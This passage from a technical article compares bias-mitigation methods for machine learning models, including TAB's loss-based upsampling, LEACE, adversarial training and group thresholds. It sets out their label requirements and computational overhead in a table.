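The adjusted decisions can be fair but of poor quality. One loan model predicted default 2.8 times as often for low-income borrowers as for high-income ones. After adjustment, it predicted default for about 40% of borrowers in every income group, although only 20% of borrowers defaulted. Part of this shift occurred because the original model used a standard cut-off, while the software chose new thresholds that gave defaulters and non-defaulters equal importance.

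*General Post-Processing Framework for Fairness Adjustment of Machine Learning Models* describes an alternative for cases where a person's group is unavailable at prediction time. A small model uses the person's other data to calculate a correction, which is added to the original prediction. Training this model requires no task labels, and the paper reports a trade-off between fairness and accuracy comparable to that of ordinary adversarial training. The main model doesn't need retraining, but the paper's experiments use an adversary to train the correction, so the method still needs a second model.

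### TAB: no protected labels and no new settings to choose

Espinosa Zarlenga, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Bias Mitigation Without Privileged Information*, rebalance data without knowing anyone's group. Their method, Targeted Augmentations for Bias mitigation (TAB), works in four steps:

1. Train the network normally and record every example's loss after each epoch.
2. Within each task label, sort the examples into two clusters with similar loss histories.
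3. Repeat randomly chosen examples from the smaller cluster until the clusters are equally large.
4. Train the network again from scratch on the enlarged dataset.

The idea is that a network first learns the examples that fit a shortcut and later learns the exceptions. In a dataset where most blond people are women, the loss on examples of blond men should therefore stay high for longer during training.

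The helper model slows down each run, and on a task with coloured digits, TAB took up to about 2.5 times as long as ordinary training. But TAB adds no settings of its own and reuses the learning rate already chosen for ordinary training. When Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues added up the time for all the runs each method needed to choose its settings, TAB was 14.8 times faster than the slowest of three competing methods and 1.14 times faster than the fastest.

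Not having to choose settings also prevents a common mistake. Without protected labels, developers usually select the settings with the highest overall accuracy, which can favour a model that relies on the shortcut. On the celebrity photographs, LfF, a competing method, reached 40% accuracy for its worst-served group with settings chosen this way. With its best settings, it would have reached about 67%.

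TAB also reached 40% on that task, compared with 35% for ordinary training and 86% for a method that used the true group labels. It did better on a bird task in which the background was the shortcut, raising the lowest group accuracy from 45% to 56%. Like ARL, TAB is designed to improve accuracy for badly served groups and does not enforce demographic parity or equalised odds. It also does not remove protected information from the representation.

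### The methods side by side

| Method | Protected labels in training | Protected label at prediction | Label types | Model requirements | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary | For at least a sample | No | Categories or continuous | Gradient training or adapted boosting | Almost none to about 100% per update, more with extra adversary updates; often many runs |
| Mean-gap penalty | Several people per group in each batch | No | Protected categories | Gradient training | Small |
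| HSIC penalty | Enough people in each batch | No | Categories or continuous | Gradient training | Small for moderate batches; grows with the square of batch size |
| Reweighting | For every reweighted example | No | Categories; continuous task labels with density estimates | Accepts weights or resampled data | Almost none |
| INLP | For fitting | No | Protected categories | Accessible representation | 6 to 14 times ordinary training time in one comparison |
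| LEACE | For fitting | No | Categories; weaker guarantee for continuous attributes | Accessible representation | One pass through the data and a small step per prediction |
| Group thresholds | For calibration | Yes | Protected categories, yes-or-no decisions | Any model with scores | Almost none |
| TAB | None | No | Task categories | Two training runs with recorded losses | Up to about 2.5 times ordinary training time |

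An adversary is still the better choice when batches have to be small. A large model may leave room for only 16 people per batch, or two for each combination of four groups and two task labels, and a penalty computed from so few people would be mostly noise. The adversary keeps its weights from one batch to the next, so it can learn a pattern from thousands of people while receiving 16 at a time.

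Adversarial training also suits equalised odds when the task label is continuous, such as the cost of an insurance claim. An adversary can take the exact cost as an input, whereas the penalties above would require grouping people into cost bands.

The case for adversarial training is strongest when several tasks will reuse a representation, because linear erasure leaves nonlinear traces of the attribute and threshold adjustment doesn't change the representation. *LEACE* describes methods that modify training, including those of Edwards and Storkey and of Elazar and Goldberg, as a promising direction if its own approach proves unsatisfactory. An adversary with hidden layers can act on nonlinear traces, although it often removes only some of them, and the contrastive method that Shen and colleagues tested hid the attribute better. Developers can also fit LEACE to the adversarially trained representation,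 which takes little computation and removes most of the linear traces that the adversary missed.
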